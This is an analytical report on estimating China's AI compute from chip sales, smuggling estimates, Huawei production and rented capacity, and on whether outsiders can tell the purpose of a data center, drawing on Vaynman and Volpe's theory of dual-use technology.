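Land, power and permit records give early warning of new data centers. A grid request or a regulator's file can appear several years before a data center opens, and land clearing usually starts about a year or more before. But the earliest steps are also the cheapest to abandon. An analyst who waits for a signed contract with penalties, or for a large equipment order, gets less notice but has much better reason to expect the data center to be built.

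Verification is easier in some countries than in others. American permits are easy to check. At Galaxy, outsiders can confirm that buildings have replaced the farmland, but they have to rely mainly on the owner and a few visitors for information about the campus's capacity and planned size.

Power contracts and permits are least useful for telling the two regimes apart. An air-quality permit lists engines and emissions, and a power contract lists megawatts, regardless of what the computers are for. Knowing who owns or rents the site can help a little. Tan and colleagues report that Envision is building all four phases of Galaxy for two large internet companies. That fits the general-purpose regime slightly better, although such companies could also develop a decisive system.

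Envision also has a reason to build that doesn't depend on what AI turns out to be. According to Tan and colleagues, returns on data centers like this one are thin in China, but the campus creates demand for the electricity and equipment Envision already produces. Inner Mongolia has more wind power than its people and factories can use, so official policy encourages companies to bring demand there. Other Chinese industrial companies are entering the business for similar reasons, and developers have announced 25 GW of projects in the region. Even if developers built all of it, cheap wind power would explain much of the construction.

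These records also would not give warning of a deal like Anthropic's takeover of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which required no new land, grid connection or building.

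## What do chip sales, imports and smuggling estimates show?

Permits and satellite images cover one site at a time, and analysts can miss a site altogether. By counting chips, they can estimate the compute of a whole country, including data centers that nobody has found. The calculation resembles a stock-take:

*chip stock = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips − retirements − re-exports*

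Analysts convert all chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. They count compute that a country's companies rent abroad separately, because someone else owns those chips and can cut off access.

### Where the figures come from

Legal imports are the easiest to measure because Nvidia reports its sales to China. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong at $5.8 billion in 2022 and $17.1 billion in 2024. Sales nearly tripled in dollars, but the article describes a collapse because China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21.5 to 13 percent.

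But dollar values are a poor guide to compute. Before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), those chips provided the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of H100s in two alleged smuggling cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. An analyst therefore has to know which chips Nvidia sold as well as how much it earned. Even then, the conversion to H100 equivalents is approximate because it ignores differences in memory. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, and a chip with fast memory, like the H20, can be more useful for inference than its rating suggests.

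Customs records offer a check because both the exporting and importing countries should record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but there are also legal explanations. Importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they sent them, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

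Hardly anyone publishes figures for retirements or re-exports. Retirements have mattered little so far, because the oldest chips are also the slowest. An A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, counts as about a third of an H100e, so if Chinese companies scrapped 100,000 of them, China's stock would fall by only about 32,000 H100e.

Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100e. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also equates 300,000 H100e with a quarter of the compute China had made or legally imported, which implies a total of about 1.2 million H100e.

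| China at the end of 2025 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 million H100e | not given |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total | 1.9 million H100e | 1.5–2.8 million |
| Share of 20 million worldwide | 9% | 7–14% |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling, so the total is more uncertain than the range suggests. The underlying data also leave out Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and other analysts' estimates, and it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them.

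### Counting chips that nobody declares

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling into China twice, once from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and once from smuggled chips sold to buyers in China.

Its researchers estimated how many chips had left the legal supply chain by listing the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public. Those cases involved about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment's explicit claims of hardware reaching China cover only $510 million. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers, and nobody has shown publicly where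 the other 50,000 went.

The researchers then reduced the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. The result depends heavily on this guess. If 200,000 H100e of chips from the known cases really reached China, the total would be 800,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 250,000 at 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

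For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters had found more than 70 dealers in 2024, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others handling orders in the thousands. The researchers used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year, then added some chips for buyers who had avoided dealers.

The central estimates were 530,000 H100e from the cases and 700,000 from the dealers, which Epoch AI combined into 660,000. The estimates are reasonably close, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Other published estimates aren't independent either. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and possibly as few as 10,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that estimate to project 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed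 part of its method from CNAS.

Searches of public documents find far less. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. The Supermicro case alone allegedly involved nearly 190 times as much. Public documents are more useful for identifying buyers than for measuring volume. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted chips, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

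A supplier can also be a Chinese-owned company operating in the United States. According to OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), the server company Inspur renamed its American subsidiary Aivres after Washington blacklisted Inspur in 2023, and Aivres kept buying Nvidia hardware and exporting it through Southeast Asia. The OECD summary is AI-generated, but Epoch AI also mentions reporting that Aivres supplied Megaspeed.

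### Huawei's output depends on memory

Huawei doesn't publish its production figures, so analysts estimate how many AI chips it can finish from how much it can get of the part that limits production. In 2026 that part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between the memory and the processor.

Epoch AI used this approach to estimate that Huawei would make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025.

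| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 1.5 million Huawei chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would supply almost eleven campuses the size of Horinger, so satellite analysts can expect to find most of them at other sites.

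"Domestic production" is a misleading label for some of these chips because they contain foreign memory or processors. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million processor dies for shell companies connected to Huawei.

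Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

These estimates can change a lot. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips that year and warned that it might make fewer. Epoch AI now estimates that it made twice that many. Part of the difference could come from how people count, since each Ascend 910C contains two processor dies and could count as one chip or two. But even a twofold error wouldn't bring Huawei close to Nvidia.

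### A forecast for China in 2026

Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it counts as one H100e. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the US government set in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States.

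Erich Grunewald, co-author of the CNAS estimate, forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so his central figure is about 800,000 H100e. He expected legally imported H200s to provide 60 percent of that compute and Ascends made in China to provide 25 percent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

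Washington permitted H200 sales to China, as Grunewald predicted, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May that Washington had approved ten buyers but Nvidia had delivered nothing. In July an American official still described H200 exports as "minimal". In November CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

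| Source of compute | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Evidence by November 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | Perhaps 50,000 on the mainland, with 600,000 in Hong Kong |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | Up to 880,000 for the full year, including some with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | No 2026 estimate |
| Total | 800,000 | Around 900,000, without smuggled chips or Hong Kong |

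The total may turn out close to the forecast, but with far fewer H200s and far more Ascends than expected. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Huawei, but half of the 1.5 million Ascends use slower memory instead. Installing that many new chips takes time, so some will not be in use until 2027.

Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips that unnamed sources place in Hong Kong. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending October 25, which is about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales, or the sources may have overestimated. Counting the Hong Kong chips as Chinese would add nearly a third to the country's stock at the end of 2025, but so far they are of no use to laboratories in Beijing.

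Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason, so the halt is not evidence of a general American export cutoff. Other legal imports may grow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. Analysts who look only for Nvidia's data-center chips would miss these cards.

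China's share of the world's compute has probably fallen during 2026, even though its stock has grown. Adding 900,000 H100e to its earlier 1.9 million brings China's stock to 2.8 million. If Nvidia adds 23 million to the 20 million that already existed worldwide, China would have about 6 percent of the total.

### Xinjiang's 115,000 chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* says one state-owned site in Yiwu County would have about 80,500 of them. The Decoder pointed out that the project documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips. American officials told Bloomberg they thought only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China.

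The officials' figure of 25,000 chips now looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 169,000 chips into China in 2024, with a low estimate of 66,000. Its central estimate for the total smuggled by the end of 2025 is 466,000. The plans in Xinjiang and Qinghai would have required about a quarter of that total, which would be difficult but possible. They would have been impossible if China had only 25,000 chips.

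Nobody seems to have published evidence that the 115,000 chips arrived. A May study by C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in documents for data-center projects across Xinjiang. Its most detailed case is a vocational school in Yanqi, where a 2024 contract called for American processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware to track students' movements, meals and curfew compliance. The chips in that contract were too weak for the export controls to cover. China Services Info's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, an official Chinese account, describes large deployments of Huawei and other domestic chips in the northwest, so some developers may have changed suppliers.

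An investment plan is even weaker evidence than a grid request, because a company can list any chip it wants. The surveillance at Yanqi is alarming for the people who live under it, but a government could run it whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology.

### Compute that China rents

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent commercially. Chinese companies' share is unknown, but a tenth of the rentable total would be 900,000 H100e, almost half as much as China owned. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a Southeast Asian cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents (about 625,000 H100e) by the summer of 2026. That is nearly as much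 as Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled chips.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict Chinese-owned companies' remote access to advanced chips. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a certain amount of compute, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than a thousandth of the compute at Colossus 2. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules.

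Reactions to the rule suggest that Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44–62 billion next year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, that amount would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, more than China's total stock at the end of 2025. This is only a rough indication, because the rule also restricts sales to five countries for other reasons and Nvidia expects other customers to take the chips.

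The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, the developers had access to these chips, but the study doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

### Why flows rise and fall

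Changes in chip flows often reflect export rules more than plans for AI. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, legal sales stopped and smuggling increased. The *Financial Times* found that dealers had sold more than $1 billion of banned chips in China in about three months. Washington relented that summer, but Beijing then told companies not to buy the chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 H20s sat idle as a result.

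Export rules can also move chips to a different country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Much of the demand came from Chinese tenants, so import figures alone could give the false impression that the four Southeast Asian governments had joined a race for AI.

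Prices help to show whether imports fell because companies lost interest in AI, which should lower prices too, or because a government blocked supply, which raises them. CNA's sources say that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips that were still in Hong Kong.

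Beijing kept Nvidia's H200 chips out partly to protect its own chip industry. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. According to a July 2026 report in *The Information*, officials were prepared to approve limited purchases for training but wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference. Officials also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

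This decision is more informative about the two regimes than the size of the flow. A government that expected the first country with advanced AI to win permanently, and expected the contest to end soon, should have been eager to add 600,000 H200s to its stock. Leaving them in Hong Kong is mild evidence that China's leaders don't believe this. Suppose there was a 25 percent chance that they would block the chips if they expected an imminent decisive weapon, and a 50 percent chance if they didn't. An observer who started at 20 percent for the weapon-like regime should then go down to 11 percent if the leaders' beliefs were always accurate, but only to 18 percent if they were right 60 percent of the time.

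But leaders who expect a ten-year race might give up compute now so that Washington can't cut them off later. The same policy could then fit a belief that AI will be a decisive weapon, on a longer timetable.

### What a chip count can rule out

Chip counts are more useful for setting an upper limit on what a country could train or run. If training a decisive system required 5 million H100e at once, China could not have done it in 2025 with chips it owned, even at the top of the range for its stock. The practical limit is lower because dozens of competing companies own those chips and use many of them to serve customers. A government that wanted to use them all for one project would first have to take control of the chips.

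China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production, and analysts can use its plans to forecast changes in Huawei's output about two years ahead. Huawei can't greatly increase its production of HBM-based chips without that memory, wherever it puts the data centers. But the forecasts rely on commercial analysts' estimates of what happens inside Chinese factories, so rival governments may find them hard to verify.

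Running a system could require far less compute than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an intelligence recursion with 10,000 artificial researchers. If each needed ten H100e (an invented figure), the total would be 100,000, or about 5 percent of what China owned at the end of 2025. A country that could not train the decisive system might therefore still be able to run a stolen copy. More efficient algorithms would also weaken the limit by reducing the compute each task requires.

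Renting is the largest gap in the calculation, because a limit based on owned chips doesn't apply to a company that can rent hundreds of thousands more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China is using compute unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. The November rule is a step toward that. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data center has Chinese customers, and that providers already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The license applications could give American officials a much better estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent, though providers that want to hide their customers may not apply.

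## Can an outside observer tell what the computing is for?

American officials could learn from license applications which Chinese companies rent computing power, but not what they do with it. Someone who knows a data center's size and owner must still find out separately whether the site trains models or serves them to users, who uses it, whether they use it for military purposes, and whether the resulting model will be decisive.

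Who uses a data center, whether they train or run models there, whether the use is military, and whether a model will be decisive are separate questions. An army could rent part of a commercial data center to run a chatbot for its payroll office, which would be military inference of no strategic importance, while a civilian laboratory trained a decisive system in the same building. Outside evidence is most useful for identifying who uses a site, because contracts and filings often name the customer. It sometimes hints at whether the site is used for training, reveals little about military use, and can't show whether a model will be decisive.

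### Chips that change jobs

A developer can move chips from training to inference by loading different software, so it could serve office workers during the day and run experiments on the same chips at night. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and doesn't disclose how it divides them between customers and research.

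Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and can use much of the computing. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* calls reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assumes chips reach only 5–20 percent of their peak performance during it, compared with 15–35 percent in earlier stages of training. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, work that even an engineer inside the data center could reasonably call either training or inference.

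### How two developers divided their compute

Most of the compute that leading developers pay for doesn't serve customers. The table combines Tom's Hardware's calculations from Anthropic's filing with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute cost | $6.8 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
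| Serving customers | 26% | up to 44% | up to 27% |
| Free access | not separate | up to 5% | up to 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | 74% | at least 51% | at least 66% |

The OpenAI figures are less reliable. They come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

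Only a small part of this spending paid for the large training runs that people tend to picture when they see a new campus. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Those final runs made up about 7 percent of the company's total compute spending. The rest of the research budget paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

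An outsider can easily misread a change in how a company splits its compute. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while the share of its compute that served customers fell from 44 to 27 percent. An outsider who knew only the change in share might have concluded that the company was losing interest in customers and putting AI to work on AI research. Each dollar of compute brought in $2.08 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 at the start of 2025. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026.

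Anthropic's spending on "training, research and internal use" would also include any AI systems doing AI research, so even these unusually detailed accounts can't show how close the company is to an intelligence recursion. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on this category in six months. At $2 an hour for an H100, a typical price in 2024, that would have rented about 680,000 H100s around the clock. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 artificial researchers. If each needed ten H100s, together they would use about 15 percent of that number. Anthropic could start running them by canceling some experiments, without constructing a building or drawing noticeably more electricity.

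### Power, networks and chips

Variation in power draw is the best physical clue to whether a site is training a model. Meta reported that when it trained its Llama 3 models on up to 16,000 H100s, power demand could jump or fall by tens of megawatts almost instantly, because all the chips paused together to exchange results or save their progress. Demand from a site that serves users should change more gradually, rising when people are awake and falling when they sleep. A utility with second-by-second readings could often make a good guess about whether a site was training a model or serving users.

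Operators have ordinary reasons to remove these patterns. Sudden swings in power use can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so operators install batteries or have the chips do pointless calculations during pauses. A service with users on several continents has a flatter daily cycle, and its operator can fill the quiet hours with research. Foreign governments rarely have access to the meter readings anyway, and satellites don't pass over often enough to replace them.

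Knowing that a site is probably training models would hardly help an observer tell the weapon-like regime from the general-purpose one. Suppose 70 percent of large sites mainly train models in the weapon-like regime and 60 percent do in the general-purpose regime. If power readings identify the work correctly 80 percent of the time, they will indicate training at 62 percent of sites in the weapon-like regime and 56 percent in the general-purpose regime. A reading that indicates training therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.11, which would raise an observer's probability for the weapon-like regime from 20 percent to about 22. These percentages are invented, but the real split probably wouldn't differ much between the regimes either, because companies competing for customers also need better models.

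Network design can rule out some uses. Training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so they need fast connections throughout the cluster. A copy of a finished model can run on far fewer chips, sometimes a single server. A data center with slow connections between its racks is therefore poorly suited to training the largest models. A fast network is weaker evidence, because a company may want a site that can do either job. Outsiders can't see the cables, so they have to rely on equipment orders or the company's own descriptions. Microsoft, for example, has said it built its Fairwater site in Atlanta on two floors to shorten the cables between chips.

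Some chips, such as Nvidia's H20, suit inference better than training. But a Chinese data center full of H20s might show only that these were the best chips its owner could legally buy. The Chinese government reportedly prefers that companies use imported chips for training and domestic ones for inference. If companies did so, the type of chip would be a better clue to its use, but a company short of chips would have a strong incentive to ignore the government's preference.

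### Remote sites and sites near cities

Under China's 2025 plan for its data centers, a center's location seems to be a clue to what its computing is for. *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that existing data centers in remote areas would concentrate on training, while new ones nearer large populations would handle inference, where fast responses matter more.

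The largest of the new projects is on a 760-acre island of rice fields in Wuhu, on the Yangtze. Huawei and the three big state-owned telecommunications companies would build data centers there to serve Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Data centers in Ulanqab would serve Beijing and Tianjin, those in Guizhou would serve Guangzhou, and those in Qingyang, in Gansu, would serve Chengdu and Chongqing.

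A data center's remote location does not reliably show that it is used for training. The campuses in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, look isolated on satellite images, but under the plan they serve users in Beijing, about 300 kilometers away. Qingyang would serve two cities, each more than 600 kilometers away.

Distance also limits inference less than the plan implies. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip takes about 3 milliseconds between Beijing and Ulanqab and about 7 between Chengdu and Qingyang. Network equipment adds to the delay, but few users would notice it, because a chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer. A remote site can therefore serve users, and a site near Shanghai can also train models.

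Training models at the remote sites also has an innocent explanation. Many of their chips sat idle for lack of nearby demand, and training was a sensible use for them because it doesn't require immediate responses. Tom's Hardware reports that China also planned to connect the dispersed data centers with Huawei's UB-Mesh networking technology, partly to sell surplus compute. If an observer discovered the connections, this commercial motive would explain them at least as well as a secret government project that needed one enormous machine.

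The plan is better evidence of the government's intentions than of what any particular site is for. The government is preparing to serve ordinary users in eight large cities, so it evidently expects wide civilian use. That fits the general-purpose regime slightly better, although the government could still set aside one remote site for something else.

### Owners, tenants and guards

Ownership records can identify the company responsible for a site, but another company may be using the chips, as at Colossus 1. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's agreement is worth up to $120.5 billion and runs into 2029. But after its initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so an analyst's correct identification of who uses these chips could be out of date within months.

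Large contracts like this one often become public because investors need to know about them, so outsiders can often learn who uses American sites, at least while companies are raising money. They learn much less about sites run by a private Chinese company, or by a cloud provider that divides one building among thousands of customers.

Ownership doesn't show whether computing is for military use. China's three big telecommunications companies belong to the state but also provide phone and internet service to more than a billion people, and the Pentagon buys AI from the same American companies that sell it to the public. An observer can learn more from purchase records. C4ADS, for example, found Chinese universities with ties to the defense industry buying restricted chips. Even then, the observer would know only who had bought the chips, and such universities also teach students and do civilian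 research.

Guards and fences are just as hard to interpret. A state close to a decisive system would surely protect it from theft and sabotage. A commercial owner would want heavy security too, because a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $30 billion, its chips are easy to resell, and the finished models are valuable to any competitor. Air-defense missiles around the site would be harder to explain commercially, although governments also defend power stations and oil refineries this way in dangerous regions.

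### A theory of dual-use technology

Telling military from civilian use was a problem long before AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty but not others. They point out that nearly every military technology has some civilian use, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains very little. They think states' success in limiting a technology depends on how its military and civilian uses are related, which they describe along two dimensions.

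Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are made and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch cheating.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and by the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread more easily. High integration makes inspections dangerous for the inspected state. An inspector checking a drone factory for banned drones may also learn about permitted drones, their weaknesses, and the country's capacity to make more in a war.

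A state can therefore need inspections but be unable to tolerate them. Vaynman and Volpe expect almost every possible agreement to fail when a technology is highly integrated and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination they call the "dead zone".

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons, from firearms to cyber weapons. They split five of these into two periods each because the technologies had changed so much, which gave them 29 cases. They rated each case on both dimensions, then examined treaties, failed negotiations and declassified documents to see what had prevented or shaped an agreement.

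| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | 2 cases: agreements with few obstacles | 6 cases: agreement possible, often with intrusive inspections |
| High integration | 16 cases: agreements with limited inspections or none | 5 cases: almost no agreements |

They judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. But they rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and knew how the negotiations had ended, which makes the result less impressive. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which nobody seems to have tried very hard to limit. The more persuasive evidence comes from technologies that became easier or harder to distinguish while the same two superpowers were negotiating.

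### Silos, fermenters and spacecraft

In the early 1960s, observers could not easily tell the Soviet missile program from the Soviet space program. The two programs shared rockets and launch sites, and the rocket that put Sputnik into orbit was a modified intercontinental missile. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with inspectors checking space rockets before launch. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

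By the end of the decade, missiles and space rockets had different jobs. A missile had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put missiles in hardened underground silos at isolated sites. Space rockets grew larger and still stood on open launch pads, where crews spent days preparing them. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States dropped, in the arms talks of the 1970s, its demand for inspections.

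Over the same years, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, the Soviet Union caught up in missiles, and spy satellites improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these changes made an agreement more attractive. But they point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the clearer picture to differences between the rockets rather than to better cameras.

Companies grow microbes in tanks called fermenters, and the same tank can produce an ingredient for a vaccine or a biological weapon. No feature like the missile silo ever came to distinguish military fermenters from civilian ones. In the online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe note that weapons programs can use standard pharmaceutical equipment and hide in institutes that do real medical research. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it, partly through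 an organization that was officially a civilian drug company.

Civilian and military chemical plants are also hard to tell apart, yet governments agreed in 1993 to let inspectors into them. Vaynman and Volpe think this worked partly because the chemical industry was mature and had few secrets left to lose. Biotechnology companies were still making valuable discoveries, and they opposed inspections. AI companies today are much more like biotechnology companies in this respect.

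Unlike missiles, spacecraft became harder to tell apart by purpose over time. Early satellites did a few specific jobs, and American intelligence was good at working out what each one was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover NASA's Space Shuttle, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration concluded that inspections might resolve such doubts but would reveal too much about other American systems.

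Bad relations alone can't easily explain this failure, because the superpowers reached agreements on other weapons during the same period. They signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections for another class of missiles but again failed to agree on space weapons.

### Where an AI data center would fit

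Vaynman and Volpe don't rate AI data centers, but in their conclusion they place AI as a whole in the dead zone, because signs of military use would be hidden in software and AI will have so many uses. In the appendix, they also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as low in distinguishability and high in integration, but they leave both out of their 29 cases because neither is a weapon in itself.

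The table applies their criteria to four kinds of facility or equipment. The ratings in the first three columns follow their assessments of rockets, biotechnology and space technology, and the last column extends the criteria to data centers.

| | Missile silo, after 1970 | Fermenter, after 1953 | Spacecraft, after 1970 | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Unlike a civilian launch pad | Same as civilian | Same as civilian | Same as civilian |
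| Development | Mostly separate | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Deployment | Isolated, underground | Resembles a medical institute | Similar orbits | Often in the same building |
| Conversion | Slow | Fast | Fast | Possibly within hours |
| Military uses | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| Civilian uses | Few | Many | Many | Many |

A data center may be even harder to classify than a fermenter. Bioweapons inspectors can take samples, and a tank that has held anthrax may retain traces of it. A chip looks the same after it switches from a military job to a civilian one. Inspectors would have to examine software or records, or the chips would need a trustworthy way to report their own use.

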